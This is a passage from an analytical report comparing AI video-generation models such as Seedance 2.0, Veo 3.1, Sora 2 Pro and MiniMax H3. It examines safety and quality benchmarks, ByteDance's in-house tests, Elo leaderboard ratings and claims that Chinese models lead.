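| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 |
| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |

The safest model had the lowest quality and the least safe had the highest. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.78, which is high but could be due to chance with only five models. Kling is an exception to the pattern, since it was both safer and higher in quality than I2VGen-XL.

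A more basic problem with the trade-off is that the quality score measures how closely a clip follows its instruction, and this benchmark's instructions lead towards harmful scenes. A model that does exactly as asked will therefore tend to score high on both quality and unsafety, while one that avoids the harmful part will lose quality marks. The HKU lab's image study avoided this problem by using different prompts for the two measures. Ma and colleagues also tested models several versions older than those in HKU's video study.

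Their results on filters are probably more useful for current systems. They tried filters that check only the text or only the image, and these failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories. A company can have both kinds of filter and still miss what the text and image mean together.

Filters can also lower a model's quality score directly. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, published a ranking of models that turn images into video on 23 October 2026. According to ifeng's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), SuperCLUE gave a zero for any task that a model could not complete because of content moderation, limits on real people or a cap on clip length. Seedance 2.5, one of the models affected, scored 64.63, behind MiniMax's H3 with 71.46. If the total is a plain average and Seedance 2.5 matched H3's average on its other tasks, zeros on just under 10% of the tasks would be enough to explain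 the gap.

Inc. Russia and Vzglyad do not say what the HKU lab did when a filter blocked an ordinary prompt in the quality test. If the lab gave blocked prompts the lowest mark, as SuperCLUE did, a model with a strict filter, such as Hailuo, could have lost quality points because of it. If the lab left those prompts out, or reworded them until they passed, the filter would have had little effect on the quality ranking.

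In FT中文网's *Chinese AI groups pull ahead of US rivals in video generation race*, Ben Chiang, founder of the production start-up Director AI, said that stricter content controls held back American tools and often made their output less realistic. He is one customer, and he can't tell how much of the difference comes from the controls and how much from the models. His company mainly uses Kling, and sometimes Seedance 2.0 or Hailuo. If Hailuo's controls are as strict as its first place suggests, they have not stopped him from using it.

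### ByteDance's restrictions and the date of the test

A safety score applies to a product on a particular date, and Seedance 2.0 changed quickly after its release. By 11 February 2026, four days after the limited test began, ByteDance had banned clips with real people as their subject, a move Sing Tao Headline links to privacy concerns. The Jimeng website and Xiaoyunque did not allow real faces at all, while the Jimeng and Doubao apps made an exception for users who had verified their identity.

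A dispute with Hollywood followed. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that a generated clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt prompted six leading studios to demand that ByteDance stop training its models on copyrighted works and block users from making clips based on them. The dispute was unresolved when the article appeared. A test like the HKU lab's can show whether a company blocks such clips, but not whether it has stopped training on copyrighted works, because a model could refuse every request for a famous character and still have been trained on the films.

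The software vendor 302.AI writes in *实测 Seedance 2.0* (2026) that the copyright dispute left the model "in shackles", which suggests that ByteDance tightened its controls on protected material too. 302.AI also says that public criticism helped persuade ByteDance to delay the API, and that business customers could not join an open test until early April. The lab could have accessed Seedance through a consumer app in February or through the API after April, and the two may have had different controls.

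Such a difference could easily move a model several places. If the five categories had equal numbers of prompts and the score were the percentage of prompts a model handled safely, new controls that blocked every copyright request could add up to 20 points. Sixth place might therefore be too low for the Seedance of October 2026, or too high if the lab used an access route with unusually strict filters. The lab could settle this by publishing the test date, access route and category scores for each model.

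### How rarely developers publish safety results

Outside safety tests matter more when developers publish few of their own. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including ByteDance and MiniMax, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch.

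SemiAnalysis looked for results in model descriptions, release notes and technical reports. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis accepted a figure or a substantive finding on topics such as harmful output, privacy or refusals, but not a general assurance that a company had tested its model. It also did not apply a result for one model to other sizes or versions of that model. This rule lowers the percentage for a company that tests its main model and then releases ten smaller versions. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, partly because companies name and count versions differently.

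The count also can't show that Chinese developers are less open than American ones, because the report had no comparable figures for the United States. A company that published no test result may still have run a test. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities. Buyers who want to know how most Chinese models handle harmful requests therefore have to rely on outside tests or run their own.

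## ByteDance's own tests of Seedance 2.0

ByteDance has published far more detail about its own tests of the model than the press accounts give about the HKU study. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0*, a technical report from April 2026, compares the model with commercial rivals on an in-house test set, SeedVideoBench 2.0. Seedance came first on every main criterion, as it did in the HKU study.

### The test set, the tasks and the raters

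The evaluation has three parts. In text-to-video, the model works from a written prompt alone. In image-to-video, it animates a starting picture. Reference-to-video adds other images, clips or sound to the prompt and includes editing or extending an existing clip.

ByteDance scores text-to-video clips from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Three cover the picture: motion quality, aesthetics and how well it follows the prompt. The other three cover the sound: its quality, how well it matches the picture, and whether it is the sound the prompt specified. For image-to-video, ByteDance replaces aesthetics with image preservation, or how well the clip keeps the look of the starting picture. Some reference-to-video scores run only from 1 to 3.

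ByteDance designed the test with experts from the media industry and brought in evaluators from advertising and game production. Software measures the more objective qualities, such as stable motion, and experts judge the more subjective ones, such as aesthetics, in a blind review. The technical report doesn't give the number of evaluators or their level of agreement.

It doesn't give the number of clips either, but the percentages imply 326 for the picture tests. Seedance's 97.55% on one motion measure is 318 out of 326, and its other picture percentages fit the same total. The averages for the 30 prompt categories fit groups of 7 to 14 clips, which also add up to 326. The sound tests have a separate set of 224 clips in 17 categories.

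These are the average text-to-video marks:

| Model | Motion | Following the prompt (picture) | Aesthetics | Sound quality | Match of sound to picture | Following the prompt (sound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.75 | 3.43 | 3.67 | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.56 |
| Kling 3.0 | 3.10 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 2.74 | 2.78 | 2.54 |
| Kling 2.6 | 2.72 | 2.39 | 3.21 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.73 | 2.59 | 2.88 | 2.62 | 2.54 | 2.24 |
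| Sora 2 Pro | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.82 | 2.76 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 2.39 | 2.59 | 3.19 | 2.88 | 2.91 | 2.69 |

The second-place model varied by criterion. Kling 3.0 came second for motion and aesthetics, Sora 2 Pro for following the prompt in both picture and sound, and ByteDance's own older model for the other two sound criteria. Seedance 2.0's narrowest lead was 0.31, for aesthetics.

Seedance 2.0 also led on all six image-to-video criteria in a comparison that included Veo 3.1 but not Sora. Its smallest lead was in image preservation, where it scored 3.31 to Kling 3.0's 3.18.

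### The usability rate

ByteDance also reports the percentage of clips with a mark of at least 3 (the usability rate), at least 4 (the satisfaction rate) and 5 (the delight rate). The aesthetics results show why the usability rate and the average mark can lead to different conclusions.

| Model | Average | Usable (3 or more) | Satisfying (4 or more) | Delightful (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.67 | 96.3% | 61.7% | 9.2% |
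| Kling 3.0 | 3.36 | 91.1% | 43.6% | 1.5% |
| Kling 2.6 | 3.21 | 90.8% | 29.8% | 1.5% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 3.19 | 96.9% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.88 | 74.4% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 2.82 | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.6% |

Seedance 1.5 has a slightly higher usability rate than Seedance 2.0, though its average score is 0.48 lower. Both models nearly always produce an acceptable picture, but Seedance 2.0 produces a good one almost three times as often. The usability rate doesn't reflect this improvement because scores of 3 and 5 count equally.

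The two kinds of figure are related by a simple formula. If p₂ is the share of clips with at least 2, p₃ the share with at least 3, and so on, then

average = 1 + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅

The usability rate is p₃ alone, so it changes only when the share of clips scoring 3 or higher changes. An average can rise because a model makes fewer bad clips, more excellent ones, or both.

The usability rate can be more informative for someone who pays by the clip. DoNews argues that a video's real cost includes failed attempts, so it depends on how reliably a model produces a usable clip. If a fraction p of clips is usable, a user needs 1/p attempts on average. For prompt following, 85% of Seedance's clips and 54% of Veo's were usable, so a user would need about 1.2 attempts with Seedance and 1.9 with Veo. A user who wants a mark of 4 or more would need about two attempts with Seedance and eight with Veo.

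A clip that follows its prompt perfectly can still have ugly motion, however, and ByteDance doesn't publish the share of clips that are usable on every criterion. The separate rates set limits on that share. For the three picture criteria together, Seedance's share must be between 79% and 85%. Veo's can't exceed 54%, and would be about 27% if its faults occurred independently. At an invented price of 10 yuan per attempt for either model, one clip with a usable picture would cost 12 or 13 yuan with Seedance and at least 19 yuan with Veo, or about 37 if Veo's faults were independent.

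### Aesthetics, category by category

ByteDance breaks the aesthetics marks down into the 30 prompt categories. Seedance 2.0 came first outright in 23 of them and tied for first in another five, twice with Kling 2.6 alone, once with Kling 3.0, once with Seedance 1.5 and once with both Kling models. The table shows some of the categories.

| Category | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 1.5 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro |
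|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual style | 4.14 | 3.21 | 3.50 | 2.92 | 3.15 |
| Long script | 4.14 | 3.14 | 3.57 | 3.17 | 2.86 |
| Natural phenomena | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 2.57 | 2.33 |
| Interaction between subjects of the same type | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.79 | 2.85 | 2.79 |
| Surreal motion | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 2.57 | 2.86 |
| Consumer visual effects | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.64 | 2.45 | 2.38 |

Seedance 2.0's two losses are at the bottom of the table. It scored 2.79 on consumer visual effects, against 3.00 for its own predecessor, and 3.57 on surreal motion, against 3.86 for Kling 3.0. Neither loss is good evidence of a real weakness, because the gaps amount to only three marks in total over 14 consumer-effects clips and two marks over seven surreal-motion clips.

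The same caution applies to the narrow wins. Seedance's lead over Kling 3.0 for interaction between subjects of the same type comes from a single mark over 14 clips, so "first or tied in 28 of 30" is less precise than it sounds. SuperCLUE treats models less than a point apart as tied, according to ifeng, and a similar rule here would turn several of the wins into ties.

Seedance 2.0's overall lead over Kling 3.0 is much more secure. The gap is 0.31, about six times its standard error of roughly 0.05, which is estimated from the spread of marks and assumes the clips are independent. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a lead that large, though bias is still possible.

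### Comparison with the Hong Kong result

ByteDance's model led on every criterion in both studies. According to Inc. Russia's list of the HKU criteria, both studies assessed aesthetics, following the prompt, sound quality and the match of sound to picture. ByteDance's motion score covers much of the HKU study's physical realism criterion. It also covers deformed bodies and objects, which the HKU lab might have counted under visual consistency. Only ByteDance gives a separate score for whether the sound follows the prompt.

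The HKU study and ByteDance's test differ on second and third place among Seedance, Veo and Sora. The HKU study ranked Veo above Sora both with and without sound. In ByteDance's test, Veo led Sora by 0.04 for motion and 0.06 for aesthetics, but Sora led by 0.22 for following the prompt and was also ahead on all three sound criteria. The table compares the gaps, using simple averages of ByteDance's scores.

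| Gap | HKU, picture only | ByteDance, three picture criteria | HKU, with sound | ByteDance, all six criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance over Veo | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
| Seedance over Sora | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Veo over Sora | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.16 | −0.18 |

On picture alone, ByteDance's test shows no clear difference between Veo and Sora, since a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. With sound, Sora leads Veo by 0.18 in ByteDance's figures, but the lead shrinks to 0.07 without the criterion that the HKU study lacks. The HKU gap between them may also be due to chance, so it remains unclear which of the two ranks higher.

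Scores from the ByteDance and HKU tests can't be compared directly because each test has its own rubric. ByteDance treats 3 as the lowest usable mark. If the HKU lab gave a 3 to clips that ByteDance's evaluators would have given a 2, Veo would score higher in Hong Kong without being any better. The 0.74-point difference between Veo's 3.47 in Hong Kong and its 2.73 in ByteDance's test therefore has no clear meaning. For the same reason, Seedance's lead over Veo, which is more than twice as large in ByteDance's test, doesn't show that ByteDance inflated it.

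Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit also have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but a fixed formula converts one into the other. One can check whether a formula of that kind works here. Suppose

HKU score = a + b × ByteDance score

The picture scores for Seedance and Veo fix b at 0.37 / 0.88, or about 0.42. With that value, the formula predicts a Hong Kong score of about 3.49 for Sora, but Sora scored 3.27. No formula of this type fits all three models, so the studies differ in more than the size of their units. They may have used different prompts, weighted the criteria differently or happened to get better or worse videos from Sora.

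Even raters who agree about every clip can rank models differently if their scales separate good from bad at different points. In the aesthetics results, for example, Veo had more usable clips than Sora (74% to 63%), but Sora had more satisfying ones (20% to 14%). Veo would therefore rank higher on a scale that gave more weight to avoiding failures, and Sora would if excellent clips counted for more.

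### The problem of a maker testing its own model

ByteDance chose the prompts, the categories and the settings for rival models, and it had an obvious interest in the result. It could have produced a favourable test without falsifying any scores, because developers know what their model does well and tend to regard those abilities as the important ones.

One image-to-video category contains prompts with a 15-second script, which is Seedance 2.0's maximum length and nearly twice Veo 3.1's usual eight seconds. Seedance scored 3.87 for following the prompt in this category, and Veo scored 2.33. Veo scored higher on short creative and portrait prompts, with 3.87 to Seedance's 3.53. Testing long scripts is reasonable because users want them, but a test with more of them will favour Seedance. ByteDance doesn't say how long the rivals' clips were or whether it joined several clips together.

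The sound categories also lean towards Chinese. Four of the 17 cover Chinese dialects, conversation, variety-show voices and opera. They account for 51 of the 224 clips, compared with 12 for the English category. Veo scored very low in some of them, including 1.20 for following prompts in dialect. But these categories explain little of Seedance's lead. Without them, its lead for how well the sound follows the prompt falls from 1.32 to about 1.2 over Veo, and from 0.64 to about 0.5 over Sora. Seedance's highest mark on that criterion was for English, at 4.25.

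Some of the rivals' clips are missing. The percentages for Seedance and Kling fit 326 clips each, but Sora's fit 315 and Veo's fit 289. ByteDance doesn't explain the gaps, but content filters are a plausible reason, since ifeng names a newer Google model, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, among those that lost marks in SuperCLUE's ranking because of filters and other restrictions. ByteDance seems to have left the missing clips out of the scoring, which gives Veo a higher score than it would get under SuperCLUE's practice of counting them as zero. If each missing clip had received the lowest mark of 1, Sora's lead over Veo on the three picture criteria would have grown from 0.04 to about 0.18.

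In a separate study, ByteDance asked evaluators to tell Seedance clips from real footage, and used the results to adjust the model's aesthetics. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it would have given Seedance an advantage over its rivals in the main test if the evaluators there had similar tastes. ByteDance doesn't publish how often evaluators in the separate study mistook Seedance clips for real footage.

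At least one figure, in a small category, also doesn't fit the stated scale. Kling 2.6 averages 0.56 for following prompts about animal sounds in image-to-video, but the lowest mark on the scale is 1. Some clips may have been given zeros, perhaps for silent or failed output, or the figure may be a mistake.

These problems probably don't explain Seedance's first place. The HKU researchers, who had no apparent stake in ByteDance's success, also ranked it first, and its leads in ByteDance's tests are large enough to survive a fair amount of bias. The size of those leads is less trustworthy, because the choice of prompts and settings can change it more easily than it can change which model comes first. ByteDance had less reason to favor either model when it compared two rivals, such as Veo and Sora, though unequal settings could still distort those results.

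### Published defeats and admitted faults

ByteDance also published results in which Seedance trailed competitors, mostly in reference-to-video. For extending an existing clip, Veo 3.1 scored 2.78 out of 3 for carrying out the task and Seedance scored 1.93. The comparison somewhat favors Veo, which can extend only clips it generated itself, while Seedance accepts any uploaded clip. For editing, Seedance came third on the same measure with 2.20, behind Kling O1 with 2.29 and Kling 3 Omni with 2.24, though it was better at leaving the rest of the clip unchanged. When copying a movement from a reference clip, Kling 3 Omni kept the first frame far more faithfully than Seedance, scoring 4.31 out of 5 to Seedance's 2.71, but its motion afterwards was weaker.

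ByteDance could have left out the tests that Seedance 2.0 lost. These losses deserve more trust than the wins because ByteDance had no reason to invent them, although a few losses do little damage to its publicity when the model won throughout the main results.

ByteDance had already listed faults when it launched the model on 12 February. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported five of them from the Chinese announcement: unstable fine detail, mismatched lip movements when several people speak, inconsistency between several subjects, inaccurate text in the picture, and poor results on complex edits. ByteDance called the model "far from perfect". The English version, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), also mentions occasional sound distortion. The technical report, published two months later, repeats most of these faults and adds visual noise and implausible motion in unusual cases.

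Some of the faults show in the scores. Seedance came third for editing, which fits the admission about complex edits. In text-to-video, it averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 for following prompts that asked for written words, which was better than any rival but still low enough to allow for misspelt text.

In ByteDance's own tests, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.86 for matching sound to picture in Chinese conversations between several people, slightly above its overall average of 3.75. Either the lip-movement fault that ByteDance admitted is rarer than its announcement implied, or the score hides the fault because it covers the whole soundtrack. A clip can have perfectly timed footsteps and still show the wrong person speaking a line. For a studio making dialogue scenes, the admitted fault matters more than the average.

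ByteDance made a stronger claim about physics in its launch post, writing that the new version "resolves long-standing challenges in adherence to physical laws". In the company's own image-to-video test, the model's clips of everyday physical reactions averaged 2.87 for motion. This was the best result of the six models but below 3, the score ByteDance counts as usable.

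## Public votes between pairs of videos

Two websites, Artificial Analysis and Arena, rank video models by public vote. A voter watches two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and picks the better one. In May 2026 Seedance 2.0 was first on Arena and, on Artificial Analysis, joint first among models with sound. By autumn several newer models had matched or passed it.

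### How votes become a ranking

The procedure in Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* is the more detailed of the two. For text-to-video with sound, it works as follows:

1. The company writes 1,000 prompts, spread evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and animation, and ten abilities, such as physics and lip movement.
2. Every model makes its clips with the same settings, normally 10 seconds of widescreen video at 1080p. A model that can't make 10 seconds uses its maximum length.
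3. For each vote, the site picks a prompt and two models, puts their clips in random order and evens out the loudness.
4. The evaluator, wearing headphones, can vote only after each clip has played for at least 8 seconds.
5. About one pair in five is a check with an answer that nearly everyone agrees on. If an evaluator fails the checks, the company throws out every vote from that session.
6. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the remaining votes at once, and repeats the calculation every hour.

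Anyone can still vote on the site, but only votes from privately recruited and screened evaluators now count towards the video ratings.

Arena is closer to a public vote. In December 2025, when Arena was called LMArena, users generated the videos and voted on them in a Discord server. ifeng, which publishes weekly summaries of Arena's results, cautions that the ratings reflect users' tastes and don't measure absolute ability. New models need a minimum number of votes to enter the list.

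### What a rating difference means

Both sites publish Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts how often voters will prefer it:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%.

In Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from about May 2026, for example, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 had 1357 points on silent text-to-video and Seedance 2.0 had 1273. That 84-point difference gives HappyHorse an expected 62% of the votes between the two, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−84/400)) is about 0.62. With sound, both models had 1211 points, so voters should have split evenly.

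Seedance's sound probably helped it catch up, but the two results come from separate sets of votes, so the 84 points don't measure exactly how much it helped. Seedance was slightly ahead on another task with sound, animating a starting image. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives it 1182 points to HappyHorse's 1168, a lead that predicts Seedance would win 52% of votes between the two.

The calculation can also compare two models whose videos voters have never seen side by side. If A beats C 64% of the time and C beats B 64% of the time, A is 100 points above C and 200 above B, so it should beat B 76% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe a model. The assumption fails for a model that is excellent at cartoons and poor at dialogue, which is one reason Artificial Analysis also publishes ratings for separate uses and abilities.

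Only differences between ratings matter, because each site chooses its own starting point. In August, Seedance 2.0 had 1191 points for image-to-video with sound on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. By late October it had 1121 on the company's *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. The rating fell because the company had started fixing Kling 3.0 Pro at 1000 points instead of Seedance 1.5 Pro. Seedance 2.0's lead over Kling 3.0 Pro barely changed, from 119 points in August to 121 in October.

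Each rating also has a margin of error. If two models have margins a and b, the margin on the gap between their ratings is roughly √(a² + b²). In the October table, MiniMax's H3 scored 1140 ± 16 and Seedance 2.0 scored 1121 ± 18, so the gap was 19 ± 24 and may have been due to chance. Artificial Analysis says its margins may be slightly too narrow, because it treats all votes as independent even when they share an evaluator or a prompt.

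### The leaders from winter to autumn

American models led Arena through the winter. On 12 December 2025, Google and OpenAI held the top six places in LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), and the highest-ranked Chinese model, from Alibaba, was seventh. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which reproduces the February standings, lists Veo 3.1 at 1392 and Sora 2 Pro at 1368. This 24-point gap implies that Veo would win only 53% of votes between the two. On Artificial Analysis, xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0, also American, ranked first in both text-to-video and image-to-video early in the year, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

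ByteDance began its limited test of Seedance 2.0 in February, but its highest-ranked model was still only 13th in Arena's text-to-video table (2026) for 6 March. By 6 April, Seedance 2.0 led the Artificial Analysis scores reproduced in Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) with 1274 points. SkyReels V4, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, had 1245.

HappyHorse appeared within days. The Next Web reports that it entered the rankings anonymously and reached first place before Alibaba identified the model as its own. It led three of the four Artificial Analysis categories for text-to-video and image-to-video while still in a closed test. Arena's voters preferred Seedance, and the site's table for 12 May 2026 has ByteDance first with 1457 points, Alibaba second with 1435 and Google third with 1372.

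Google's Gemini Omni Flash took the lead on Artificial Analysis in the summer. Around 17 July it was first for text-to-video with sound, at 1240, and Seedance 2.0 was second at 1225, according to figures the video company Hedra (2026) copied from the site. MiniMax's H3 arrived at the end of July. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* reports that H3 ranked first for video editing, second for text-to-video and third for image-to-video. H3 has open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained network, but MiniMax did not release the part that produces 2K resolution.

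Alibaba released Wan 3.0 in August. Build Fast with AI found it ranked first for text-to-video with sound on Artificial Analysis, with 1242 points. It entered Arena's top three in the first week of September, according to ifeng. The software company Pinggy (2026) wrote in a guide dated 12 October that Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 had taken the top of the leaderboard over the summer.

### The latest standings

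These are the leading models, and some lower-ranked ones, for image-to-video with sound on Artificial Analysis in late October. The prices are for one minute of video through each developer's API.

| Place | Model | Rating | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 | 1140 ± 16 | $4.80 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max | 1138 ± 15 | $2.55 |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1138 ± 17 | $34.12 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1132 ± 17 | $9.12 |
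| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1127 ± 16 | $12.00 |
| 6 | MiniMax H3 Max | 1125 ± 17 | $5.76 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1121 ± 18 | $22.45 |
| 13 | Veo 3.1 | 1028 ± 17 | $24.00 |
| 17 | Kling 3.0 Omni Pro | 1004 ± 17 | $8.40 |
| 18 | Kling 3.0 Pro | 1000 (fixed) | $10.08 |

The top seven models are nearly level. Even H3 should win only 53% of votes against Seedance 2.0, and Seedance 2.5 only 52% against its predecessor. The eighth model is 35 points behind the seventh. Kling 3.0, released in February, was still among the top five for text-to-video with sound in May, so its position here shows how fast the field moved.

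In a later revision of the rankings, H3 leads the downloadable models for text-to-video with sound, with 1159 points in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Kling 3.0 Pro is fixed at 1000 on that scale too, so H3 should win about 71% of votes against it. H3 also leads the downloadable models for image-to-video, with 1133 points in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*.

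The Chinese models have slipped on Arena. ifeng reports that in the week of 9 to 15 November, Seedance 2.0 ranked sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth. Small differences in rank mean little, because Arena treats gaps within the margin of error as ties.

Seedance 2.5, H3 and Wan 3.0 may have come out too late for the HKU study, but HappyHorse-1.0 was available in the spring. In the May table for videos with sound, it was level with Seedance, and every other model was at least 112 points behind. Seedance's win in the HKU study is therefore less convincing if the lab didn't test HappyHorse, the model most likely to have changed the winner.

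### Why votes and marks can disagree

The votes put the three models with published HKU scores in the same order as the study. In the May table for videos with sound, Seedance 2.0 has 1211 points, Veo 3.1 has 1094 and Sora 2 Pro has 1072. At those scores, Seedance should win about 66% of votes against Veo and 69% against Sora. The votes also suggest that Veo ranks above Sora, which the HKU study and ByteDance's own tests left unclear. Veo's lead of 22 points is larger than the margin of error for the gap, about 13 points, but with that lead Veo should win only 53% of votes against Sora.

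However, votes and scored tests can give quite different results for the same models. SuperCLUE published its scored test of image-to-video in October, at about the same time as the Artificial Analysis table above. ifeng reports that H3 scored nearly seven points more than Seedance 2.5 in that test, and that Seedance 2.5 tied with Kling V3 Pro at 64.06. Artificial Analysis voters, by contrast, rated Seedance 2.5 level with H3 and preferred it to Kling 3.0 Pro about 69% of the time.

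Much of the difference probably arises because SuperCLUE scores blocked tasks as zero, while voters can judge only clips that exist. In its video-editing rankings, Artificial Analysis rates a model on the prompts it completed and notes if it declined any. A strict filter can therefore greatly lower a model's SuperCLUE score while barely affecting its rating from public votes.

A vote also doesn't record how much better one clip is than the other. Suppose model A scores 4.0 on six of ten prompts and 1.5 on the other four, while model B scores 3.8 on all ten. If voters always choose the higher-scoring clip, A wins 60% of votes and gets a rating 70 points above B's, even though A averages 3.0 and B averages 3.8. A user who needs every clip to work would choose B, though one who can throw away bad clips might still prefer A.

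Artificial Analysis shows clips of at most 10 seconds, which favours models whose videos look good straight away and gives a story less time to become incoherent. Seedance 2.5 can make 30 seconds in one pass and take dozens of reference files, but neither ability counts in a vote on a 10-second clip made from one image and a prompt. This may be why voters put it only 17 points above Seedance 2.0.

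Voters may not notice a missing instruction, because a quick vote rewards the first impression. In tests by 虎嗅网, H3's clips looked more polished, but Seedance 2.5 carried out more of the instructions. A rubric with a separate mark for following instructions requires graders to check for omissions.

The contrast has weakened because Artificial Analysis now shows evaluators short hints about what each prompt tests. It also uses deliberately difficult prompts and retires those that no longer distinguish between models. Arena's users choose their own prompts, which are closer to everyday use but may include many scenes that every strong model handles well.

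In an article republished by FT中文网, the *Financial Times* says such votes are more trusted than most benchmarks because developers train their models to do well on benchmarks. Voting on unseen clips reduces this problem because it is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions, but developers can still tune a model to produce the lighting and camera movement that voters like.

### Do Chinese models lead by a wide margin?

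According to the headline of the interview that Sina reposted, Jiang said that Chinese video models are far ahead for the first time. As a test of this claim, the table shows the number of Chinese models in each top ten and compares the best Chinese model with the best model from anywhere else.

| Ranking | Chinese models in top ten | Lead of best Chinese model | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
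| Arena, text-to-video, 6 March | 1 | −34 | 45% |
| Arena, text-to-video, 12 May | 3 | 85 | 62% |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound, about May | 7 | 117 | 66% |
| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound, August | 7 | 9 | 51% |
| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound, late October | 6 | 2 | 50% |

Jiang's claim fits the spring of 2026 well, when a 117-point lead meant that voters preferred the best Chinese models about two times out of three. By mid-July, Gemini Omni Flash had taken first place in text-to-video with sound, and the best Chinese model was 15 points behind. In October, the best Chinese model was level with FLUX 3 Max, from the German company Black Forest Labs. The claim was probably out of date when Sina reposted the interview on 24 November, although it may accurately describe the models in the HKU study.

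Chinese companies still had more strong models than anyone else. In August, nine of the top ten text-to-video models on Artificial Analysis were Chinese. The Next Web lists them as H3, Seedance 2.0, SkyReels V4 and two versions each of Wan, HappyHorse and Kling. Five companies made them, and Alibaba alone made four. Counting versions can exaggerate a country's strength, as it did for the United States in March, when Google had six of Arena's top ten. The October table has six Chinese models and four others, but each group comes from three companies: MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba for the Chinese models, and Google, xAI and Black Forest Labs for the others.

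The words "for the first time" are harder to check. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* notes that Chinese models had repeatedly ranked at or near the top over the previous couple of years, and it counted five in the top ten on Artificial Analysis on 15 February, before Seedance 2.0 had a full set of votes. So a Chinese model in first place was not new, but the size of the spring lead may have been. In the HKU lab's own image test of 2025, ByteDance's Dreamina led Midjourney, the best American generator, by only 29 points, which means it would be expected to win about 54% of comparisons between the two.

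### Explanations for the Chinese lead

The most common explanation is data. The *Financial Times* argues that ByteDance and Kuaishou can train on their apps' enormous video libraries, which outsiders can't easily copy at scale. *Trung Quốc chiếm ưu thế trong cuộc đua video AI*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, adds that the short-video industry gives Chinese developers eager customers and fast feedback. This fits the early success of Seedance and Kling. But Google owns YouTube, and experts cited by the *Financial Times* think this gives Veo an advantage too. A huge video library seems helpful but not essential, since MiniMax and Black Forest Labs took the top two places in October without a video platform of that size, while Kling fell to 17th despite Kuaishou's library.

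Some experts told the *Financial Times* that Chinese companies have also been more aggressive in using copyrighted material. The evidence is indirect. Users made Seedance clips with characters from Marvel films and *South Park*, and ByteDance faced legal threats and promised stronger protections. A model that can draw a famous character was almost certainly trained on material showing it, but that doesn't show that Chinese developers used more copyrighted footage than American ones. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* says ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance 2.0's training data, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

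Ben Chiang of Director AI told the *Financial Times* that American tools would "constantly run into errors" and refuse requests without explaining why. Several other developers and creators found Chinese models easier to use because of their looser content limits. These looser limits help explain why studios choose Chinese models, but they explain less about blind votes, because a refused request usually produces no clip to vote on.

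The Next Web puts more weight on the choices of American laboratories. OpenAI closed Sora, Anthropic never made a video model, and Google remained the main American competitor. Reports that OpenAI moved Sora's computing power to coding and business products support this explanation, which explains well why so few American models were in the August top ten. It doesn't explain why voters already preferred Seedance 2.0 to OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1, which the two companies built while both were still competing. Google's return to first place in July suggests that an American company willing to spend the money could catch up quickly.

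The last explanation is cost. According to SGGP's article, H3 costs a third as much as similar popular products, and the *Financial Times* found that Chinese platforms are often cheaper for individual creators. At October prices, H3 is cheap, but Seedance 2.5 is the most expensive model in the table, at about seven times the price of H3, and Seedance 2.0 costs nearly as much as Veo 3.1. ByteDance has also asked some American business customers to commit about $2 million in advance, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*.

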